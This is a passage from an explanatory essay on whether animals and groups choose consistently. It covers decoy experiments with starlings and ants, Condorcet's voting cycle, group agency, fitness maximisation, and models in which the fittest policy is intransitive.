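The first test used no decoys. Ten starlings chose between the large and quick keys and also received as much free food as one decoy or the other would have supplied. They preferred the large key in both cases, but more strongly when the free food was scarce (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time). A difference in food intake was therefore enough to change how strongly the birds preferred the large key.

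The main experiment used 12 other starlings in two groups of six. Every bird spent 20 sessions with each decoy, and the analysis used the last five. In one group, the birds ate whatever the keys delivered, so they ate more in the sessions with the slow decoy. In the other, the experimenters added food so that the total was the same with both decoys. They then looked at trials in which only the large and quick keys were lit.

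When intake varied, the birds tended to favour the large key more in sessions with the small decoy, but the difference was marginal (p = 0.06). When the experimenters equalised intake, they found no difference (p = 0.68). The direction of the marginal effect also supports the hunger explanation, because theories of decoys in people predict the opposite, that the slow decoy would help the large key.

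Schuck-Paim and colleagues also compared trials with two lit keys to trials with three. When both kinds of trial came from sessions with the same decoy, lighting the decoy key did not significantly change either group's choices. An apparent violation of regularity arose only in the group whose intake varied, and only when the two kinds of trial came from sessions with different decoys. In that comparison, the quick key received a larger share of choices when three keys were lit than when two were (p = 0.049). We would expect this pattern if the food the birds had already eaten affected their choices and the sight of a decoy did not.

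However, each group had only six birds. A result of p = 0.06 in one group and p = 0.68 in the other does not establish that the groups differed, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues did not test that directly. With so few birds, a modest effect of the decoys themselves could easily have gone undetected. In the equalised group, two birds' preferences had not settled in one of the treatments. Leaving them out did not change the result, but it left only four birds. The best evidence comes from the ten birds tested without decoys and clearly shows that hunger can change the strength of a preference, but the evidence that decoys have no other effect on starlings is weaker.

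Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that a well-fed starling chooses the worse key more often because it loses less by doing so. Suppose the benefit of having eaten *n* units of food is the square root of *n*. For a bird that has eaten 4 units, the large key is worth 0.55 more than the quick one. For a bird that has eaten 20, it is worth only 0.31 more. If birds make fewer mistakes when the loss from a mistake is larger, the hungrier bird will choose the large key more reliably, even though both birds rank the keys the same way.

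Some of these mistakes may be useful. Berg and Gigerenzer mention animals that occasionally choose an option that yields less food to find out whether it has improved. Such sampling can make choices look intransitive, although it helps the animal in a changing environment.

### Hungry marmosets and thirsty mice

Hunger also made monkeys more consistent. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, Yamada (2017) had six marmosets choose between every pair of five foods, including banana, white bread and sweet potato, twice when sated, twice when moderately fed and twice when hungry. On average, 15.8% of the possible sets of three choices formed a cycle when the monkeys were sated, 15.4% when moderately fed and 5.4% when hungry. A monkey choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three foods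 are cycles. The sated monkeys were only somewhat more consistent than that.

Yamada found no significant change in which foods each monkey liked. As with the starlings, hunger seems to have made the monkeys follow the same ranking more reliably, whereas the ranking of the diner with the lamb and the coffee changed. But the monkeys made only two choices for each pair in each condition, and their scores for the foods correlated only moderately between conditions (0.40 to 0.53), so the study could have missed some changes in taste.

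Mice did better on an easier test. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) gave 15 mice a choice of water dispensers in their home cage. The dispensers differed in how much water they gave (6, 14, 19 or 22 microlitres) or in how often they gave it (20%, 50%, 70% or 80% of visits). The mice's choices satisfied transitivity, regularity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the mice only had to prefer more water to less, or a better chance of water to a worse one. Rivalan and colleagues point out that, with one exception, animals had violated these conditions only when the options differed in more than one respect. The jays had to weigh raisins against danger, but the mice faced no such trade-off.

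### What currency do starlings maximise?

An animal could have a stable ranking even if an observer doesn't know what determines it. Biologists who study foraging often assume that animals maximise some measure of energy, which they call a currency. Three candidates are the energy gained per minute (the gross rate), the energy gained minus the energy used, per minute (the net rate), and the energy gained per unit of energy used (efficiency).

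These measures can favour different behaviour. Suppose a bird gains 10 units of energy a minute and uses 4 when it flies, but gains 6 and uses 1 when it walks. Flying has the higher gross rate (10 against 6) and the higher net rate (6 against 5), but walking is more efficient (6 units gained for each unit used, against 2.5). If flying uses 6 units a minute instead of 4, its net rate falls to 4, so walking now has the higher net rate as well, though flying still has the higher gross rate.

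Kacelnik's group at Oxford used such differences to find out which currency fits starlings. They set the amount of flying required for one reward at 11 levels. At each level, they adjusted the amount of walking required for another reward until the birds chose flying and walking equally often. The net rate predicted these 11 points of indifference better than the other currencies did.

This is good evidence about what the starlings were trading off, because a formula fixed in advance matched their choices at many levels of effort. But the experimenters could not have picked the net rate by thinking about evolution alone. All three currencies seem plausible measures of success, since a bird benefits from eating quickly and from not wasting effort. The experimenters could decide between them only by looking at the birds' choices, so citing the same choices as proof that starlings maximise what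 evolution requires would be circular. Predicting some new choice would be a fairer test.

The same formula does not automatically apply to other tasks either. With the coloured keys, the best simple predictor of starlings' preferences leaves out the minute's wait between trials, although the wait affects how much they eat in a day. The starlings' preference for the large key cannot by itself show whether they took the wait into account. The large key gives more food per minute, but a standard formula in psychology that also ignores the wait, dividing the amount by the delay plus one second, gives that key the higher value too (5/11 against 2/5).

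### How much can state explain?

It is reasonable to explain inconsistent choices by a change of state, but this can explain too much, as two experiments on jays show. In one, some jays first made a series of choices that let them store about 62 raisins, while others could store only 25. All then chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tunnel and three raisins deeper inside. The jays with fewer raisins were more willing to go deep. Schuck-Paim and colleagues reinterpret this result, suggesting that these birds had more to gain from the extra food, which made it worth the danger.

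In the other experiment, the experimenters gave each jay 250 extra raisins to store. The jays then became more willing, on average, to go deep, which looks like the opposite result, although the effect was not significant for any individual bird. Nevai, Waite and Passino (2007) set out to explain this experiment in *State-dependent choice and ecological rationality*.

Nevai and colleagues offer a model that can accommodate both. Let *x* be the size of a jay's store and *V*(*x*) its prospects of surviving and breeding. Going deeper into the tunnel brings *g* extra raisins but adds *d* to the chance of being killed. Apart from occasional errors and a general bias towards safety, the extra food is worth the danger if

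*g* × *V*′(*x*) > *d* × *V*(*x*)

where *V*′(*x*) is the improvement in the jay's prospects from one more raisin. The left side is what the jay stands to gain, and the right side is what it stands to lose. If each extra raisin helps less than the one before, a larger store lowers the left side and raises the right, so a richer jay should always be more cautious. But suppose the curve of *V* is S-shaped, because a small store will not last the winter whether or not it has one more raisin in it. On the lower part of the curve, each raisin helps more than the last, and a richer jay may be bolder.

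An S-shaped curve is plausible for a bird that depends on its stores all winter, but it is hard to decide where on the curve a jay stands. A jay stores tens of thousands of items a year, and the model predicts that 250 more would make no difference if the jay took them all into account. Nevai and colleagues therefore suppose that the jays acted as if they had only about 1,000. They chose this figure to fit the jays' behaviour, and justify it by noting that other animals steal stored food and that much of it rots.

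If biologists can place a jay at whatever point on the curve fits its choices, the model fits an increase in boldness, a decrease or no change. Hodgson makes the same complaint about utility functions that depend on circumstances, and here the circumstance is the animal's state. But if experimenters measure the state separately, they can test whether the animal has one ranking in each state, and they may find that it does not.

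Researchers could look for evidence of a bird's state that does not come from its choices, such as its weight, what it has eaten and how quickly it starts to feed. Schuck-Paim and colleagues measured the last of these in starlings. In the group whose intake varied, the birds were slower to make their first peck in the sessions with more food (p = 0.003), which suggests that they were less hungry. In the group with equal intake, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

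A decisive experiment would change the menu while holding the animal's measured state constant, then change the state while holding the menu constant. The experimenters would also have to specify beforehand which way hunger should push the choice, because, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues concede, theory alone rarely settles this. If the inconsistency disappeared when state was constant, and a change of state alone brought it back, the animal would have been consistent all along. If two menus still produced conflicting choices at the same weight, intake and speed of feeding, hunger could not explain them. Nevai and colleagues suggest similar controls for jays, such as keeping some in captivity for a time or giving them a constant surplus of food, to reduce doubt about the size of their stores.

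A defender could still appeal to something unmeasured, such as the balance of nutrients in an animal's diet or what the animal has learned about future options, both of which Schuck-Paim and colleagues mention. These are real possibilities, but whoever proposes one should say how to measure it.

Experimenters also need to know an animal's state while it is learning. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven starlings chose between two options with the same delay to food. One had been the better option in the setting where the birds learned about it, and the other the worse option in a different setting. The birds chose the one that had been better 69.7% of the time. Hunger at the moment of choice cannot explain this, because each bird faced both options at once. If hunger is responsible, it must have acted during training.

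## Ant colonies: consistent groups made of inconsistent members

When an ant colony moves to a new nest, scouts visit several sites and the whole colony eventually settles in one, though no single ant chooses it. An experimenter can still change which nests are available and see where the colony ends up, just as she can change the flowers in front of a hummingbird. The colony's choices can therefore be consistent or inconsistent in the economist's sense. The same is true of each ant's choices, but a colony and its ants may differ in consistency.

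### How a colony moves house

*Temnothorax* ants live in rock crevices and hollow acorns, and a colony of 50 to 200 can fit inside a nutshell. They favour dark cavities with small entrances. If something wrecks their nest, scouts search separately for another. A scout that accepts a site fetches a nestmate to see it, and the nestmate may fetch others. Stephen Pratt, a biologist at Arizona State University, explains in ASU News' *Ants compete, recruit to identify best colony* that the number of ants visiting and advertising a good site grows rapidly. Once the number of ants there reaches a threshold called the quorum, the scouts carry over the queen, the young and the remaining ants from the old nest.

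Better nests attract recruits faster, and biologists have offered different explanations. One possible explanation is that each scout recruits more readily to a better nest. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) used mathematical models to show that a simpler rule could also explain the pattern. In this model, each ant has its own quality threshold, recruits to any nest above it, and otherwise keeps searching.

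Suppose that, of 100 scouts, 30 would accept either a good nest or a poor one, 60 would accept only the good one, and 10 would accept neither. If they are equally likely to find either nest first, 15 of the 30 that would accept either settle on the poor nest and 15 on the good one. The 60 that accept only the good nest all settle there, some of them after rejecting the poor one. The good nest ends up with 75 ants and the poor one with 15, although no ant has compared the two.

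Real ants behave much like this. In tests described by the University of Bristol, colonies could move to a poor nest nearby or a good one further away. Of the ants that visited the near nest first, 41% later switched to the far one, whereas only 3% switched in the other direction. Very few ants seemed to compare the nests by visiting each several times, but whole colonies ended up in the better one.

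*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* tested whether those few ants made the difference. It used radio tags and automatic doors to keep any ant that had visited the good nest out of the poor one, and vice versa. The colonies still moved quickly and accurately. Ants that had seen only the poor nest searched more afterwards, as the threshold rule predicts.

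### Decoys for colonies and for single ants

In 2009 Pratt and his student Susan Edwards tested whether decoys influence colonies' choices, as they do people's choices of cameras and beer. AnimalWise's *The Rational Ant* (2011) describes how they built nests from balsa wood and glass microscope slides, varying the size of the entrances and using plastic filters to control the light. Nest A was dark but had a large entrance, which is harder to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies split roughly equally between the two.

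Edwards and Pratt then added a third nest, a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the originals. One decoy had a small entrance like B's but was even brighter inside. If ants responded as people do, this decoy would have made B more popular. A few colonies moved into a decoy, but the others still split evenly between A and B.

With 26 colonies, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Adding the decoy camera raised the share of people choosing the camera it resembled by 16 percentage points. A shift of that size would have changed the choice of about four colonies. But if each colony were equally likely to choose either nest, the number choosing A would still differ from 13 by four or more about one time in six. The even split is therefore better evidence against a large decoy effect than against a small one.

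In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) later compared colonies with single ants by giving both the same difficult choice between two nests, with and without an unattractive decoy. Isolated ants' preference between the two good nests depended on which decoy they had experienced, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whole colonies kept the same preference whatever the decoy.

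This is more surprising than the familiar way crowds cancel out individual errors. If 100 ants each make random mistakes, the mistakes tend to average out. But a decoy pushes every ant in the same direction, so averaging their choices doesn't remove the error. If the colony had simply taken a vote among ants that had each inspected all three nests, it should have made the same mistake as they did.

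### Why colonies escape the decoy

The proposed explanation is that most scouts in a colony never make the comparison that misleads a lone ant. A lone ant has to visit several nests itself, while a scout in a colony usually assesses only one and responds to that nest's qualities. A scout that has seen only nest B does not know how much worse the decoy is, so the decoy cannot make B look better.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested this explanation by timing the ants. A second option should slow down a chooser that compares its options, but speed up one that assesses them separately and takes whichever reaches the required standard first. For example, if a single nest is equally likely to win acceptance in 100 or 200 minutes, the average wait is 150 minutes. With two such nests, the colony waits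 200 minutes only if both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 125.

The experimenters offered single ants and colonies a good nest with a small entrance, a poor nest with a large entrance, or both, and measured how long they took to finish moving the brood. Single ants took longer with two nests than with one, while colonies took less time (p = 0.04 for each). But colonies that chose the good nest were no faster with two nests, and single ants that chose the poor nest were no slower. The overall contrast still supports the idea that lone ants compare nests and colonies mostly don't.

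Single ants usually choose well between one good nest and one poor one, but choose almost at random among four of each. Colonies do equally well in both cases, because each scout still assesses only a few nests.

Lone ants and colonies also differ in how long they take to choose a nest. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* starts from the idea that a chooser should decide faster when two options are similar in quality, because a mistake would matter less. Colonies do this, but lone ants take longer when the nests are similar, as people do.

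Ants are inconsistent when an experimenter isolates them and gives each one the colony's task of choosing between nests. It would be unfair to conclude from this that ants are irrational and colonies are not. Sasaki and colleagues point out that workers rarely make decisions alone, and that evolution has not shaped them to maximise their fitness as single animals. Besides, a scout that has seen only one nest accepts or rejects it rather than choosing between nests, and those decisions may be perfectly consistent.

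### The limits of a colony's consistency

Sulis and Khan (2023), in *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, review work by Nigel Franks and colleagues showing that colonies can rank nests on several features at once. In some conditions, they do this by something like a weighted sum. A chooser that scores each nest this way has a utility function, so its preferences cannot form a cycle while the weights stay the same.

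The weights a colony gives to a nest's features don't always stay the same. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which colonies first chose between a nest with a small entrance and one with a dark interior. Then 26 of the colonies made choices in which only the size of the entrance differed. Ten of them had chosen the small entrance before this experience, and 17 did afterwards. Another 28 colonies made choices in which only the light differed, and the number choosing the dark nest rose from 16 to 19, a change small enough to be due to chance. If experience changes the weights, a colony may have one consistent ranking now and a different one later.

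Recruitment can also make a colony inconsistent. Ants that join a site bring in more ants, so an early lead tends to grow. Sulis and Khan describe a model by Nicolis and colleagues in which the best strength for this feedback depends on the number of options. A colony whose recruitment works well with two nests might therefore divide its choices differently among five, even if every scout judges each nest as before.

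Colonies are not always more accurate than single ants. National Geographic reports an experiment in which ants chose between a dark nest and one whose brightness the experimenters could adjust. Colonies chose better than single ants when the difference was slight, but worse when it was large. This may be because some ants recruited others to the wrong nest early on, which cannot happen to an ant choosing alone.

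### Condorcet's committee

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered that the opposite can also happen, and consistent members can form an inconsistent group, like the three imaginary worms whose majority preferences among smells formed a cycle. Suppose a town will build a park, a library or a pool, and a committee of three decides by majority vote. Each member has a transitive ranking:

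| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Cleo | Pool | Park | Library |

The park beats the library, the library beats the pool and the pool beats the park, each by two votes to one.

The cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the winner. If the committee first votes between the park and the library and then puts the winner against the pool, the park wins the first vote and the pool wins the second. If it holds back the park instead, the library beats the pool and then loses to the park. Even though the members' preferences stay the same, whichever option enters last wins.

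Each of the three committee members can rank the options in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. A cycle cannot occur if the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose the committee is setting a budget, and its members want to spend 2, 5 and 9 million. A proposal of 5 million beats any lower one, because the members who want 5 and 9 vote for it. It also beats any higher one, because the members who want 2 and 5 vote for it. The park, the library and the pool cannot be arranged along such a line, because the middle option would never be anyone's last choice, and each of the three is last for someone.

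Ant colonies can also avoid cycles by combining workers' yes-or-no responses. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) analyses a group whose members can only answer yes or no to each option and have different thresholds for saying yes. More members say yes to a better option, so the group picks the best one by going with the most yeses. The paper also reports that colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, preferred the better of two options, and that their workers had varied thresholds.

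Counting yes votes prevents cycles even if the members disagree about which options are better. Each option's score is the number of members who accept it, and ranking options by score is always transitive. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each say yes to their top two, every option gets two votes. The committee is then indifferent among them, which is a consistent ranking but doesn't help it choose. Counting prevents cycles only if the members judge each option on its own. If Ana would accept the library when the alternative is the pool but not when it is the park, the scores depend on which options are being compared, and the cycle can return.

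### When a group counts as one agent

An economic agent is whatever makes choices that fit a ranking, so the answer depends on whose choices we examine. In the decoy experiment the colony qualifies and the isolated ants do not. On the committee each member qualifies, and the committee doesn't. We cannot settle the question for a group by testing its members, or for the members by testing the group. (Whether the parts of an organism have interests in common is a further question, about evolution rather than consistency.)

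Jørgensen and colleagues give a formal test for when a group counts as one agent. It uses two models of the same events. The detailed model describes every member, while the simple model replaces the group with a single chooser. A rule *τ* translates what the members do into what the group does. For a colony, it might turn the movements of 100 scouts into "moved to nest A". A second rule *ω* translates changes in the detailed model into changes in the simple one, such as turning "the experimenter darkened nest A" into "nest A got better". The simple model is valid if

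P(*τ*(*V*); *y*) = P(*V*\*; *ω*(*y*))

for every change *y* that *ω* covers, and also when nothing changes. Here *V* is everything that happens in the detailed model, *V*\* is everything that happens in the simple one, and P gives the probabilities of the outcomes after the change. In other words, we can make the change among the members and then summarise the result, or summarise first and make the matching change to the single chooser, and the predictions must agree. The group is an agent if the single chooser in a valid model always does what gives it the most utility on average.

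The committee fails the test if utility may depend only on what the town builds, because no utility function of that kind predicts all three votes. In Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation, countries passed the test approximately when they adopted the median of their citizens' votes on pollution. Those votes could not form Condorcet's cycle, because pollution levels lie along a line and each citizen has one favourite level given what other countries do.

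A group can also pass when its members are consistent but have goals different from the group's. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a two-part learning program called an actor-critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and tries to make its predictions accurate. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a valid simple model of a one-step version of the program contains a single agent that maximises reward.

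Their theory is stricter than the economic definition in one respect, because it requires a non-trivial agent to use different rules in different situations. They prove that a group cannot be such an agent if its members' rules never change and the simple model keeps all the information that the group responds to. A colony whose scouts had fixed thresholds would therefore not qualify, just as the thermostat did not. If the colony moved to a place where dark nests flooded, its scouts would keep recruiting to them. Its choices would still fit a ranking, so an economist could count it as rational.

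## The organism as a maximiser of fitness: how far the analogy with utility holds

An observer works out what a shopper, a worm or an ant colony maximises by watching what it chooses. For organisms, evolutionary theory suggests another candidate, fitness, without relying on their choices. Natural selection tends to leave behind organisms that survive and breed well, so biologists often describe an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, much as economists describe a shopper as if she were trying to maximise her utility.

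### Grafen's analogy

The biologist Alan Grafen developed a formal theory that treats an organism as an agent with an optimisation problem. The agent's instrument is its phenotype, meaning its body and behaviour. The phenotypes it could have had form a feasible set, like the bundles a shopper can afford, and an objective function gives each one a score. Grafen argues that under many conditions natural selection leads organisms to the phenotype with the highest score, provided we choose the right function.

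Suppose a bird can lay up to nine eggs, and each egg in the nest lowers every chick's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Four eggs then produce 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 surviving chicks on average, five produce 2.5, and six produce 2.4. A bird that lays five maximises her number of surviving chicks without calculating anything, because her ancestors laid five and left more descendants than birds that laid four or six.

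When organisms affect their relatives, the function has to be inclusive fitness, which also counts those effects, weighted by relatedness. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half. If a bird gives up one chick of her own so that her sister can raise three more, her inclusive fitness rises by ½ × 3 − 1 = ½. In general, helping raises inclusive fitness if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper. The biologist William Hamilton proposed this rule in 1964.

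The analogy works neatly as long as the effects of different animals' behaviour simply add up. Suppose they don't, because a bird who helps her sister loses 1.2 chicks and gives her sister 2, but if both help, each gains a further 0.6. Suppose also that a bird's utility is her own chicks plus half her sister's. If her sister never helps, helping changes her utility by ½ × 2 − 1.2 = −0.2. So when neither sister helps, each is maximising her utility given what the other does.

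But selection would not leave them there. Suppose helpers are rare, but a helper's sister is also a helper half the time. A helper whose sister also helps gains 2 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 1.4 chicks, and one whose sister doesn't help loses 1.2, so helpers gain 0.1 on average. The other birds gain almost nothing, so helping spreads. Without the extra 0.6, both calculations give −0.2. Treating the sisters as rational agents therefore gives the right answer when the effects of helping are additive, but may give the wrong one when they aren't.

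### A score that does not come from choices

Unlike utility, fitness can in principle be measured by counting offspring, without knowing what the organism prefers. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, give the example of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and they die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. The behaviour looks self-destructive, but biologists can test whether it is adaptive by checking whether the males that engage in it have more offspring.

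Since the two measures are separate, they can conflict, as they did for the imaginary animal that always took the least nourishing food. Some real insects lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Such an insect maximises something like shininess, which used to be a good guide to water.

Fitness also has a scale, which a shopper's utility lacks. Four surviving offspring are twice as many as two, and the size of the difference affects how fast a trait spreads.

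The claim that organisms maximise fitness can therefore be false, and theory does not guarantee it. Sickle-cell trait is a familiar counterexample. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have higher fitness than people with none, who lack its protection, or people with two, who have a serious disease. But when two people with one copy have children, on average only half of the children inherit exactly one copy, so selection cannot give everyone the fittest combination, however long it continues.

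Fitness may not even provide a ranking. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* reports that selection among the viruses inside yeast cells, and among the cells themselves, produced populations less fit than their ancestors. If each new type beats the one before it but the last loses to the first, a single number for each type cannot predict the winner of every contest.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch (2015) notes that the idea of selection as a maximising process has a bad reputation among population geneticists, but that biologists in other areas still widely describe organisms as if they were maximising fitness. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha sides with the geneticists on the theory. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha concludes that no theoretical result justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness,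 so biologists must defend it case by case with evidence.

The biologist Andy Gardner thinks this misses the point. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he argues that biologists use the idea of an agent to make predictions, not to certify that a trait is perfect. To say that a trait has an optimum, we have to say whose goal it serves and what that goal is. Theory supplies both, so a biologist can predict how clutch size, for example, should differ between species and test the prediction without believing that any bird lays exactly the best number of eggs. This seems a fair defence of the method, but it claims less than the economist does. A GARP test checks whether the shopper's actual choices maximise something, while Gardner needs only that real organisms vary in the direction biologists predict from the optimum.

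### Two theses about organisms

Okasha separates two claims that biologists and philosophers make when they call organisms agents. One is that organisms really are agents, and that this helps to set them apart from hearts, species and other biological things. The other is that treating organisms as if they were agents is useful for explaining how their behaviour evolved. A rat that kills a malformed pup behaves as if she knew it would not survive and did not want to waste food on it. We can use that description to find the adaptive explanation even if the rat knows nothing of the kind.

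The first thesis concerns what organisms do now, so it would apply equally to an organism built in a laboratory. The second depends on their evolutionary history. The philosopher Lenny Moss sorts the two into realist and anti-realist views of agency in nature. His division is a little sharper than Okasha's own, because Okasha allows that an organism we treat as an agent may also be one.

Okasha matches each thesis to a concept of agent. He thinks the flexible agent comes closest to fitting the first. The concept of a minimal agent is too undemanding and that of an intentional agent too demanding. The rational agent is irrelevant, because people who say that organisms are agents mostly have in mind how organisms pursue goals and adjust to circumstances, not how they choose among options. But the flexible agent is an imperfect fit, because cells and immune systems are flexible too, so flexibility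 cannot be what makes organisms distinctive. Okasha suspects that what is missing is autonomy. Some philosophers explain autonomy by the way an organism, unlike a thermostat, continually makes and replaces the parts that keep it going.

For the second thesis, the right concept of an agent depends on the kind of explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains evolved behaviour by attributing imaginary beliefs and desires to the organism, as with the rat, so he needs the concept of an intentional agent. Grafen needs only the economist's rational agent, with fitness in place of utility.

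### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent helps explain its traits only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. A cactus easily meets this condition. Its spines protect it from animals that would eat it, so we can describe them as part of its strategy for surviving.

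Some flowering plants do not maximise their fitness, because genes in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, stop them producing working pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. Suppose a normal plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A male-sterile plant puts the resources it saves into seeds and produces 120, but fathers none. Its mitochondrial genes reach 120 offspring instead of 100. Each seed a plant mothers or fathers receives half the genes in its cell nuclei, so the sterile plant passes on the equivalent of 60 full sets of these genes instead of 100. Male sterility can therefore spread through the mitochondria while it reduces the plant's fitness. Okasha concludes that we can assign sterility as a goal to the mitochondrial genes but not to the plant.

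Wilson objects that we don't have to make this move from the plant to its genes. We could say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, or has decided on the whole to put up with sterility. People have conflicting motives too, and we still treat them as agents unless the conflict is extreme. Wilson also points out that Okasha's condition, read strictly, would exclude almost every organism, since few are free of genes that spread to the detriment of the rest of the body.

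His second point is stronger than his first. Unity of purpose does seem to come in degrees, and a plant with sterile flowers still has roots and leaves that serve its fitness. But saying that the plant "tolerates" sterility only redescribes what happened, and the word could have been used with either result. Someone who assumed that the plant was maximising its own fitness would have wrongly predicted good pollen. Asking instead which genes travel through the seed would have led them to predict the sterility.

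Sometimes descriptions at two levels are both right. On Gardner's account, a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can be described as maximising its own inclusive fitness or as part of the whole body's response to infection. Because the body's cells are clones, what is best for the cell is best for the body, and both descriptions give the same predictions.

Unity of purpose is also different from the economist's consistency. The sterile plant fails Okasha's condition even if it makes no choices. An animal whose every trait serves its fitness might still choose in cycles, and so inconsistently, if doing so were good for its fitness.

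### When the fittest policy is inconsistent

Selection favours organisms that do well in the situations they actually meet, and consistency across menus is at most a side effect. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* makes the general point that selection does not operate by principles of coherence. Still, doing well and choosing consistently may seem bound to coincide. If every option adds a certain amount to an animal's fitness, an animal that always takes the option that adds most is ranking options by a number, so its choices cannot form a cycle.

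The argument is weakest where it assumes that each option adds a fixed amount to fitness. Bateson and colleagues note that biologists have usually believed this, and cite a 1997 paper in which Alasdair Houston disagreed. In 2007 Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer published a model in which the fittest behaviour is intransitive. As Veit (2024) describes it in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, an animal tries to survive the winter by choosing among three ways of foraging. Each supplies the same amount of food if it succeeds, but they differ in their chance of success and in the risk from predators. When the animal's reserves are neither full nor nearly empty, the best policy includes an intransitive cycle of choices.

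A two-day version with simple numbers produces the same pattern. A small bird can spend the day in three kinds of place:

| Place | Chance of finding a meal | Chance that a predator kills the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 25% | 0% |
| Hedge | 50% | 20% |
| Field | 80% | 25% |

The bird burns one meal a day and starts with one meal in reserve. If it eats today, it can go wherever is safest tomorrow, because it will live whether or not it finds anything. If it does not eat today, it must find a meal tomorrow or starve. Only two of the three places exist where it lives, and they are the same two on both days.

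Take a bird with a thicket and a hedge. If it is fed tomorrow, it will sit in the thicket and survive for certain. If it is hungry, its best chance is the hedge, where it escapes predators and finds a meal with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Its chance of surviving both days is therefore:

- 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 if it spends today in the thicket
- 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56 if it spends today in the hedge

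The hedge is slightly better. The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table:

| Places available | Chance of surviving both days | Better today |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket and hedge | Thicket 55%, hedge 56% | Hedge |
| Hedge and field | Hedge 56%, field 57% | Field |
| Thicket and field | Thicket 70%, field 69% | Thicket |

The bird should choose the hedge over the thicket, the field over the hedge, and the thicket over the field. If all three places are available, it should choose the thicket, which gives 70%, compared with 69% for the field and 64% for the hedge. If the field is then removed, the bird should switch to the hedge, even though it was not going to visit the field today. The best policy thus violates both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

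The field matters even on a day when the bird avoids it, because the bird can go there tomorrow if it is hungry. With a field nearby, a bird that is hungry tomorrow has a 60% chance of surviving the day, so it does better to spend today in the thicket. If it has only a hedge to fall back on, hunger is more dangerous, and it does better to take a risk today. The cycle disappears if the bird has two meals in reserve or none. With two, it needs no food and should rank the places by safety, with the thicket first and the field last. With none, it has to eat on both days and should reverse that ranking.

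The bird is still maximising its chance of surviving both days. That chance depends on a complete policy, such as "thicket today, then thicket if fed and field if hungry", and ranking policies by it gives a transitive order. The cycle appears only when an observer records the first step of each policy and treats it as a choice between places. Veit, following Okasha, also concludes that we should assess the strategy rather than the single choice.

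In the model, selection would remove a mutant bird that chose consistently. A bird with a fixed ranking of the three places at this level of reserves must go against the table in at least one row, whatever its ranking. It therefore survives less often in that environment and no more often in the other two.

McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston reached a similar conclusion in 2014 with a model in which options take different amounts of time. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates it with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose she has ten months before her loan falls due. House A takes four months and earns £50,000, and house B takes ten months and earns £80,000. If these are the only houses for sale, she should buy B. Then house C, which takes six months and earns £40,000, comes up for sale. She can now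 earn £90,000 by renovating A and then C, and she should start with A if another buyer is interested in it. Adding C changes her first purchase from B to A, even though C is the least profitable of the three.

These models also complicate the idea of testing birds at constant hunger, because the bird in the two-day example has exactly one meal in reserve in every row of the table. The cycle is caused by what the bird can expect to find tomorrow, which weighing it would not reveal.

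An experimenter can test this explanation because she controls the future menus as well as the present one. Without such a test, an explanation that appeals to an animal's expectations could easily be made to fit any behaviour. Suppose she opens only two places each day but always opens all three the next day, and the birds have time to learn this. Then the thicket is worth 70%, the field 69% and the hedge 64%, whichever pair is open, and the birds should stop choosing in cycles. If they carried on, either the model would be wrong about them or they would be following an old rule in a new setting, like the insects on the cars.

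This does not mean that cycles are common. The cycle in the two-day example depends on differences of one percentage point, and small changes to the numbers remove it. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, researchers tested which of several genotypes flies preferred as mates, and compared the number of cycles in those preferences with the number in 100,000 randomly generated preference networks. The flies' choices were largely transitive, and flies that could choose had more offspring.

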